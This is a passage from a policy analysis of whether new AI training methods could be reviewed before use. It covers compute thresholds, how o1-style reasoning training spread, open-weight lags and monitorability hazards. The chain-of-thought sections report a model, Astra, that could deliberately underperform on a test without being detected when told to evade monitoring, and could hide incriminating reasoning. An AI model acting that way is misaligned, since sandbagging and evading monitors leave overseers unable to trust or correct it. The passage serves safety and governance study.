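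These comparisons cover a few pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) provides a broader check, using open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose base versions had equal perplexity (another way of expressing loss), capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

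Loss can also improve much faster than capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Improvement in capability scores sped up much less. The compute-equivalent measure often requires converting a gain in loss into a gain in ability, and this conversion has to allow for a rate that changes.

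### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / g^t after t years. If g is 3, it will take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, after two years. If g is 6, it will take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

| Yearly rate | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
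|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to 凤凰网. If progress is sixfold a year, that change would offset 15 months of it.

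The calculation estimates how much less computing today's capabilities will require for someone who has the latest methods. A company without them will need more, and one that has them may use the savings to train a stronger model and stay above the threshold. The result also depends on the starting point. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then give about a threefold saving. If so, matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations. The constant rate is also a simplification, because methods don't arrive at an even pace.

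### Which method deserved the credit?

Suppose methods improve sixfold in a year. One method with a sixfold gain could account for this, but so could nine methods that each bring 22%, since 1.22^9 is about 6. A rule requiring review of every method with a more than twofold gain would catch the single big one and miss all nine small ones. The term b in Ho and colleagues' formula includes everything that computing doesn't explain, including better data.

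Some evidence suggests that a few large steps produced most of the gains in pretraining. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs experimentally and attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance of model size and data. If the total gain were a factor of 1,000, the switch to the Transformer would account for a factor of 1,000^0.72, or about 145, and everything else together for a factor of about 7.

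A history like that favours method review, since reviewers would need to focus on only a few methods. But they would have had to recognise the Transformer's importance early, and its advantage was much smaller in small experiments. At about 10^15 FLOP, all the tested improvements together gave a gain of only 7.9.

It is harder to tell what has driven progress since 2024. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing fits only roughly, because OpenAI didn't release o1 until September. Still, according to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

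In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up, by a factor of about 2, but not until late 2025. Many people attribute the later speed-up to AI systems that help with research, an explanation nobody offered for the earlier one. The blogger suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both and reached Anthropic later.

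Computing used for research may also explain some of the progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was responsible for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below 50%, assuming that Anthropic also gave its faster researchers more computing for experiments. In the paper's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. If this is right, some of the gains that yearly estimates credit to better algorithms come from computing used to find those algorithms, instead of for the final training run.

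Determining how much one method contributes requires training otherwise identical models with and without it, preferably at several sizes. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that AI companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months and urges them to publish the data.

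## How do training methods spread?

OpenAI never published the algorithm behind o1, but within about six months outsiders had a public recipe for training reasoning models, with code and data. Most of the documented spread of training methods is through published papers and the answers of released models. Staff who change employers also carry knowledge, but this is harder to document.

### From o1 to a public recipe

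OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The announcement revealed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning, and that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. It gave no algorithm, training data or model size, but it showed how much a rival could gain. On average, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME and o1 solved 74%.

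OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them only a summary that the model wrote. Its stated reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable, and competitive advantage. A rival with the raw text could have trained its own model to imitate o1's reasoning.

One important piece, DeepSeek's group-relative formula, had been public for seven months. But few people knew which pieces mattered, and many early guesses were more complicated than what later worked. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) lists attempts that searched through trees of possible reasoning steps or had several models work together. It reports that none of the many attempts had openly reproduced o1's clear improvement with longer thinking.

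*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a guide to reproducing o1, describes two methods that one team tried. The team first built trees of reasoning steps, had GPT-4 refine some of them, and trained a model on the result. It then tried distillation. OpenAI's smaller model o1-mini showed only summaries of its reasoning, so the team prompted it to expand them. An open model with 72 billion weights, trained on these expanded answers, beat o1-preview (the early version of o1) on the AIME. This doesn't establish that it beat o1-mini, which also outscores o1-preview. The team's own account, *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), covers the 71 days from OpenAI's announcement to 22 November. It calls such distillation widespread but often undisclosed, and the team itself withheld some details because of OpenAI's terms of use.

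On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the release of o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and a paper on the method. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1 cost about $294,000 at rental prices, not counting the base model and the experiments on smaller models. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights each, and released them.

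The cheapest imitation appeared before the end of January. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each, and selected 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted. They then fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on these examples for 26 minutes on 16 chips. This took about 7 chip-hours, which would cost $14 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. That figure excludes the cost of preparing the data and of training the base model, which someone else had paid for. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

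That beat o1-preview's 44.6%. But the cheap model scored 59.6% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview, so the $14 of training improved its skill in competition mathematics more than its general ability.

DeepSeek's paper didn't fully explain its method either. *DAPO* (2025), published on 17 March, says that both OpenAI's announcement and DeepSeek's paper hide key details, and that other researchers were still struggling to reproduce the results. The DAPO team released its code, its data and four techniques for making large-scale reinforcement learning work. Using a base model of 32 billion weights, the team reached 50% on the AIME in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, which had reported 47% for the same base model. It took outsiders 56 days to improve on this part of DeepSeek's work.

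| Date | What appeared | Model size (weights) | AIME 2024 | Reported training effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | Secret | 44.6% | Secret |
| 22 November 2024 | *O1 Replication Journey* | 72 billion | Above o1-preview | Fine-tuning on o1-mini's answers |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | $294,000, without the base model |
| January 2025 | s1 | 32 billion | 56.7% | 26 minutes on 16 chips |
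| 17 March 2025 | *DAPO* | 32 billion | 50% | Half the steps of DeepSeek's comparable run |

### Copying answers and rediscovering the method

A released model spreads a skill faster than a paper does. In May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) compared eight collections of reasoning examples from outside DeepSeek, ranging from 817 examples to 1.4 million. R1 had written most of them. DeepSeek had kept its own 800,000 examples private, but this made little difference. A model with 32 billion weights scored 72.7% on the AIME after training on the largest public collection, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size had scored 72.6%.

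Some of these scores may be too high because the training data may have included questions from popular tests. Only two of the projects reported a proper check for this, and one of them, Light-R1, found that questions from a common mathematics test had leaked into several of the other collections. Light-R1 removed such questions from its own data and still reached 73.0%, so the main finding doesn't depend on leaked questions.

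Distillation transfers only what the teacher model can already do, so a developer who wants to go further needs a better teacher or has to run reinforcement learning itself. *O1 Replication Journey* warns against relying on distillation for a similar reason.

DeepSeek's route to the same result as OpenAI's o1 looks much more like independent discovery than copying. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't add any on purpose. But the base model's knowledge ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so those answers came from older models. The first reasoning model that DeepSeek built on this base model then learned from questions with checkable answers, without worked examples. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek found the same method as OpenAI, because OpenAI's is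 still secret.

The announcement probably helped the method spread. Before September 2024, spending heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning was a gamble. Afterwards, laboratories knew that the approach worked, that it kept working with more computing power, and roughly how good the results could be. A research group that knows a problem has a solution can persist through failed experiments that would otherwise make it give up.

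This is why secrecy protected OpenAI's lead less than some people expected. After o1 came out, the think tank CFG suggested in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that closely guarded algorithms could let some laboratories pull ahead. For this method, secrecy held competitors back for a few months. It may protect a lead for longer when a method's success is less visible from outside. A cheaper way to run pretraining, for example, could stay unnoticed for years, because customers see only the finished model and rivals would have no result to aim at.

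### Knowledge that moves with people

A new method often starts with very few people. The contribution statement in *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing the group-relative algorithm, writing its first version and introducing simple rule-based rewards. Two colleagues refined the algorithm. One of them and a fourth researcher showed that rewarding only the final answer leads a model to reason at length. These four people developed the central ideas, although the paper names 18 core contributors and many others who built the software, data and tests.

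Three of the four core contributors to *DeepSeekMath* were interns from Chinese universities when they did that work. All three were later core contributors to R1, so DeepSeek kept them, but they could easily have taken the algorithm's details to another company. The R1 paper marks at least five of its authors as having left the team, none of them core contributors.

Researchers who leave a lab may not take code or documents, but they remember what worked and what failed. Papers rarely report failures, and knowing about them can save a new employer months of experiments. In mid-2025 Meta recruited several researchers from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on o1 and became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. R1 and DAPO were public by then, so the basic idea behind o1's training was no longer a secret, but such a hire adds experience of running the method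 at full scale.

California law does little to slow this down. It makes almost all non-compete clauses void, so a researcher can leave a San Francisco company and join a rival the next day. British employers can enforce such clauses if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had barred some staff from joining competitors for up to a year. DeepSeek published R1 in the fifth month after o1's release, and would have done so even if everyone who understood o1 had been barred from joining a rival for that whole year.

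Trade-secret law applies in both places, but it works better against copied files than against experience. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. The stolen files concerned chips and data centres, not a training method. Stolen model weights let a thief use and fine-tune a model, but they don't show how the developer trained it. The training code, data and experiment records do, and a few engineers' notes may take up far less space than a large model's weights.

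None of this evidence measures how much staff movement contributes to the spread of training methods. In the reasoning case, papers and released models are enough to explain how outsiders caught up. Staff movement probably matters more for methods that companies keep secret and nobody can infer from a model's answers.

### What companies still publish

Even companies that release their models' weights hold back much of the training recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that DeepSeek released neither the training data nor the exact settings for R1.

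Companies with closed models publish less. OpenAI's announcement of o1 contained test results and a few sentences about the training. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had started delaying strategically important generative AI papers by six months. If rivals moved as fast as they did with o1, they could match a method's results before such a paper came out.

This secrecy affects who a publication rule would reach. If such a rule had applied to reasoning training, DeepSeek and the DAPO team would have had to submit their papers, while OpenAI, which used the method first and had the strongest models, would have had nothing to submit. The rule could still have slowed the followers, but it would have given companies another reason not to publish.

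### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long an advantage lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines a model's lag at release as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score on the same index and the day its weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
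|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These figures show no clear trend. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, 64 days before Moonshot released the Kimi weights on 4 November. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. An American regulator therefore can't slow the closest open-weight follower by regulating American companies.

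Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks models can complete, and cites an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on hacking skills as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public. Hacking is one of the dangers that safety reviewers worry about most, so the longer figure may be the better guide for them.

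All such comparisons depend on the benchmarks used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that past models should not all be measured with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. They also point out that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If this is right, R1 was further behind in practical use than the 130-day lag suggests, and the more recent lags are a better guide to the practical gap.

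Raschka also counts the lag from a closed model's public release. Companies may have had equally good private models earlier, in which case the real lag is longer. The lag measures how quickly followers match a model's ability rather than how quickly any particular method spreads, since a follower may have caught up through distillation, a method of its own or more computing power.

### How long does a reviewer have?

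A 90-day review that started when OpenAI announced o1 would have ended on 11 December 2024, 40 days before R1 came out. The same review of a model like Claude Fable 5.1, started at release, would have ended too late, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched that model after 64 days. California's default schedule for reports on internal use, once every three months, is about as slow. If the review started three months before release, it would finish on release day, before any of the time competitors need to match the model had passed.

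The time before release depends on the company. OpenAI must have known for a while that its method worked before it told anyone, but the public doesn't know how long. Only a reviewer with access to the company's internal work could use that time.

Early review is more valuable when a method spreads fast, because the number of people a reviewer has to deal with grows quickly. In the summer of 2024, a reviewer worried about reasoning training would have needed to talk to OpenAI and perhaps a few other companies. By May 2025, the relevant knowledge was in public code, at least eight collections of training examples and a large number of downloaded models, none of which can be recalled.

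A regulator's refusal to allow a training method is also harder to enforce when developers in other countries can arrive at the method independently. An American regulator who had stopped OpenAI would not have stopped DeepSeek, which was working in China with an algorithm it had published before o1 existed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused on its own, and that the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did.

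Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit training and ban keeping more than 16 high-end chips (of the H100 type) together outside monitored facilities. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on exactly 16 such chips. Even under this very strict limit, someone with a good base model and a stronger model's answers could have done the same in less than half an hour. The treaty would also restrict research, with violations checked through interviews and whistleblowers. Stopping a method from spreading would therefore take much more than a filing requirement.

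The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a reviewer has options besides refusing a method. The benefit of a refusal lasts roughly until competitors catch up, which present evidence suggests takes a few months if the refusal applies in only one country. That delay may be useful if someone spends it fixing security flaws or preparing defences. A notification keeps much of its value even if a rival finds the method the next week, because the reviewer can start writing tests for the new skills at once, and those tests will work on the rival's model too.

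Speed and discretion matter more than thoroughness when reviewing a new training method. OpenAI disclosed very little about o1, but that was enough to start a wave of attempts to reproduce it. If a regulator announced that it was examining a promising new kind of reinforcement learning, others could start trying to reproduce it months before the company had released anything.

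## Can the danger of a method be judged before a model uses it?

A reviewer can judge some of the danger in advance. The reviewer can often tell from a method's description whether it would let developers train outside monitored data centres, or let a model reason without writing anything down. It is much harder to tell from the description how capable the resulting models will be, and small experiments only partly help.

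### Four hazards

A new training method can make models capable of harmful things that no earlier model could do. It can cut costs, so that more people can afford a model that only a few companies could build before. It can let developers train models without the large data centres that a government can find and watch. It can also make models harder to inspect, so that developers notice bad behaviour late or not at all. Many methods carry more than one of these hazards.

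| Hazard | What the description shows | What takes a trained model to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Raises capability | Which skills the training rewards | How big the gain is, and which other skills come with it |
| Cuts cost | Savings from doing the same calculation faster | Savings from learning more per operation |
| Escapes monitored data centres | How much data the chips must exchange | How good the resulting model is |
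| Makes models harder to inspect | Whether the design allows long unwritten reasoning | How well the written reasoning matches what the model does |

Some methods that only make training cheaper are easy to recognise. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pretraining innovations and marks 13 of them as mathematically equivalent to what developers did before. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises one of the Transformer's basic calculations so that chips waste less time moving data. Training without it would produce essentially the same model, only more slowly, so a reviewer can tell from the description that any danger comes from cheaper training. The other 23 can change the model, and someone has to train a model with them to learn how much they help.

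A reviewer can also spot most methods for training across scattered sites. Chips normally combine their updates after every training step, which takes very fast connections, so developers put the chips close together. Newer methods such as DiLoCo let groups of chips work separately for many steps. If the groups exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step, traffic between them falls by a factor of 500, and slower long-distance links may be enough. The same paper warns that such progress could seriously challenge rules that limit large training runs.

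### Half of the important methods were cheap to develop

The paper, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, examines whether a regulator could find important new methods by watching for large experiments. Barnett took the 36 innovations from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models with well-documented training, and from their predecessors. For each one, Barnett found the publication that introduced it, added up the computing used for every model in its experiments, and noted the speed of the hardware.

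Of the 36 innovations, 18 took less than 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for a single model, including nine that took a negligible number of operations. The Transformer was one of the 18. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in all, on one machine with eight chips. Capping experiments at the amount of computing used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would capping them at eight H100 chips.

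Experiments have been using more computing, though. Among innovations that took a measurable amount, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Of the eight from 2024, seven took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to around 1,000 H100s. A trigger based on the size of experiments would therefore catch more new methods in future than it would have in the past, at least until researchers learned to use less computing.

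Barnett's figures cover only published experiments, so they leave out failures, and they cover neither post-training nor the secret methods of closed companies. They also omit most of the later tests of whether a method still helped in bigger models. The first paper on a method may cost almost nothing, but a company will usually spend a lot more on testing the method before using it in a frontier run, and those larger tests give reviewers a second chance to judge its danger.

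### How small tests mislead

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows how much a method's apparent value can depend on the size of the test. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, all under 30 million weights, and compared how much computing each design needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach a weak level of performance and 29 times less to reach a stronger one. By extending the fitted curves, they estimated that its advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and, for an early style of Transformer, about 352-fold at 2023 budgets. Most of the other changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain, and that gain hardly grew with size.

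The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^−p for the old design and as C^−q for the new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. The compute-equivalent gain is then

gain = k × C^(1 − p/q)

where k is a constant. Take p = 0.075 and q = 0.1, invented round numbers. The gain grows as C^0.25, so it rises tenfold whenever compute rises 10,000-fold. A reviewer who measures a gain of 5 at 10^19 FLOP should expect 50 at 10^23. But if the true exponent is 0.2 the answer is about 32, and if it is 0.3 the answer is about 79. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their own extrapolations are sensitive in this way.

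One small test is therefore poor evidence, and a series of tests at different sizes is much better. The leading companies probably have such series already. Davidson guesses that they measure progress by using last year's curve of performance against computing power to estimate how much computing power the old methods would have needed to match a new model. A reviewer with access to a company could ask for those curves.

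Even a good series of tests can miss a change that matters only at large sizes. The better balance between model size and data made little difference at the sizes where researchers first studied it, but a large difference at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than the old ones in small tests but better in big runs. Neither the reviewer nor the developer would have reason to worry about such a method until someone tried it at scale.

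Researchers can also disagree about how much a widely used method helps. In a mixture of experts, only part of the network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant twofold gain, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with compute. No one has a clean curve showing how the gain from reasoning training changes with scale. Forethought thinks this gain probably depends strongly on scale, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on and small models level off early, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

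Forethought concludes that as training runs grow, the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes too large to overlook. Even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM today, so if nobody had invented the Transformer in 2017, someone would probably have found it since. Blocking such a method early may therefore gain little time if training runs keep growing. If a government capped the size of training runs instead, these methods would bring smaller gains, and there would be less need to restrict the research.

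### Readable reasoning as a ground for review

The case for advance review is stronger when the hazard is that people can no longer inspect the model. Developers use automated monitors to check a reasoning model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. This works partly because a Transformer can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back to carry out a long chain of reasoning.

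In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere asked developers to keep models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They recommended that developers test how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding what to train and deploy. A developer might reject a new architecture that reasons unreadably, or return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training. Their concern rests on research showing that some kinds of training make written reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. They accepted that a method that greatly improved a model's behaviour could be worth a small loss of readability, so they didn't ask for an absolute rule.

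One part of this hazard is measurable before training starts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a measure in 2026 that counts the longest series of calculations a model can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard Transformer the depth is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

A reviewer needs only a model's architecture, training recipe and planned settings to calculate its depth. A model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192 that processes a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Redwood Research found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. If the designers send the model's internal state through all its layers four times before each token, the depth becomes 34,400. If the model can take 1,000 reasoning steps without writing any text, the depth becomes 8.6 million.

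Meta's Coconut method shows how early such a warning could come. It lets a model feed its internal numbers back into itself instead of turning them into words. On one logic test, GPT-2 using Coconut matched the 98.8% accuracy of written reasoning with about a tenth as many tokens, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). The GPT-2 tests could not show what Coconut would do for a frontier model, but the method's description was enough to show that the reasoning no longer appeared as text.

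The depth measure misses what training does to a model whose architecture stays the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves it unchanged even if the model's reasoning turns into gibberish. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) also reports that the same kind of reinforcement learning makes reasoning more informative with some training data but not with others. A reviewer would therefore have to examine the trained model.

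Ordinary progress can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects similar evidence about pretraining. A reviewer who flagged only unusual architectures would miss this gradual loss, but flagging every improvement in pretraining would cover nearly everything the companies do.

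### What developers have reported since

In March 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. On 1 September the press reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had a new architecture. According to Fortune (2026), the technique, called "recurrent depth", uses less computing on each prompt but leaves part of the reasoning unexpressed. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

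OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. The overview also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that preserving readable reasoning remains a core goal.

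Outside experts predicted from a description of the method that readability would decline, and the company's tests of the trained model found a decline. The prediction would be a very good example of foresight if the architecture was the cause, but the cause is disputed. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 call who was then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks a deeper architecture may have contributed significantly. An outsider can't settle this without a comparison model that has the old architecture and the same training.

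OpenAI tested and published, as the 2025 call asked. It is harder to know whether it gave readability much weight when choosing the architecture. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, helped write the call and has since warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Constantin adds that in Europe, the Code of Practice makes this kind of reporting a filing to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring degrade "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it hasn't defined the limit.

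Anthropic did not carry out its training plan as intended. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected two other models, and nobody noticed for a long time. A reviewer who had approved the written training method would also have missed the error, because it was in the software. To catch it, the reviewer would have had to inspect the training code or logs.

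In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute concludes from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Training can also repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to reason more briefly, then trained it further so that its reasoning contained more information about its final output. On science questions, the second step restored 56% of the lost readability and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens, but on competition mathematics it restored only 24% of the readability. Another AI model scored readability, and the original loss was small, from about 3.8 to 3.5 on a scale of 0 to 4. Still, a reviewer who worries about a new method might approve it on condition that the developer adds a repair step and tests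 the result.

### Two past methods before an imagined reviewer

Suppose a reviewer had received the Transformer paper in June 2017. It presented a way to translate between languages that worked better and took less computation. The design suited large groups of closely connected chips, so it didn't help anyone train models outside data centres. It probably didn't make inspection harder either, since LSTMs already passed unreadable numbers from word to word. A rule that flagged large gains in efficiency might have caught it, since its advantage over LSTMs was about 77-fold by the later estimate. But the reviewer would have had no reason to connect a translation system with hacking or biological weapons, and would almost certainly have approved it.

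A reviewer who returned to the method when someone wanted to scale it up would have had much more evidence. By 2020, OpenAI was training GPT-3, a Transformer, with thousands of times as much computing as all the experiments in the 2017 paper, and OpenAI had two smaller GPT models to study.

A reviewer's verdict on reasoning training would have depended on when and where they assessed it. An outsider who read DeepSeek's formula in February 2024 would have seen only a modest gain on a small model and let it pass. A reviewer inside OpenAI that summer could have seen scores that kept climbing with more training, which would have been enough to predict a large gain in mathematics and coding and to order hacking tests. But the reviewer could not have told from those scores how far the skill would carry over to other fields, such as laboratory biology.

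The same reviewer would have faced a trade-off. Reasoning training raised capability, but it also gave developers long written chains of thought to monitor, which Korbak and colleagues call a unique opportunity for safety. Refusing the method because it raised capability would have given up that opportunity. A review body that scored only capability would therefore have judged the method wrongly, or at least incompletely.

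### Ten important papers in 10,000

If dangerous methods are rare, even an accurate reviewer would struggle to pick them out. Suppose 10 of 10,000 papers on training methods matter for safety. A reviewer who catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 8 papers that matter and about 500 that don't.

- Of the 10 that matter, the reviewer flags 8 and misses 2.
- Of the other 9,990, the reviewer flags about 500.
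- That makes about 508 flagged papers, of which 8 matter, or 1.6%.

If a full review took one expert two weeks, the flagged papers would require about 20 years of work, nearly all of it on harmless methods. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 58 flagged papers, 50 of them still harmless. The assumed catch rate is also generous, since the imagined reviewer above missed both the Transformer and DeepSeek's formula when they were published.

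Supporters of method review can reply that review could be limited to methods a developer is about to scale up. Suppose developers pick 100 of the 10,000 papers for large runs, and these include all 10 that matter. With the same accuracy, the reviewer flags 8 of the 10 and about 4 or 5 of the other 90. Roughly 64% of the flags are now correct, because the developers' own experiments have already filtered out most of the papers.

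The reviewer should also be more accurate, because by then there are tests at several sizes, a planned architecture and a training recipe. A false alarm does less harm if a flag leads to extra tests instead of a ban.

This reply is good, and it probably captures most of the practical value of method review. It is weaker for methods that are cheap to use at full strength, such as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and for methods that are already public when a developer plans the large training run.

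## How do the life sciences review dangerous research in advance?

For about fifty years, biologists have tried to judge experiments by their likely results before anyone carries them out. In the United States, much of this effort concerns dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A researcher who expects an experiment to make a germ more dangerous must say so when applying for federal funding. Reviewers then decide whether the work can go ahead and with what precautions. The government has rewritten these rules several times since 2012, and in July 2026 it replaced part of the review with a funding ban.

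### From accidents to misuse

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and make people ill, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They concluded that the research should proceed under strict guidelines, as Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) recount in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*.

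The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. Universities that take NIH money for such work still need approval from a local biosafety committee. But the Asilomar participants focused on accidents and largely left deliberate misuse aside.

Misuse became a much bigger worry in 2001. Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had created a mousepox virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. Others feared that someone could do the same with smallpox. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed expert review of seven kinds of experiment, those that would:

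- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a germ resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a germ more virulent, or make a harmless one cause disease;
- help a germ spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it evade diagnosis or detection;
- make a germ or toxin usable as a weapon.

Every item on this list is a result. A list of techniques would have been much less useful, because harmless and dangerous projects use the same gene-splicing methods.

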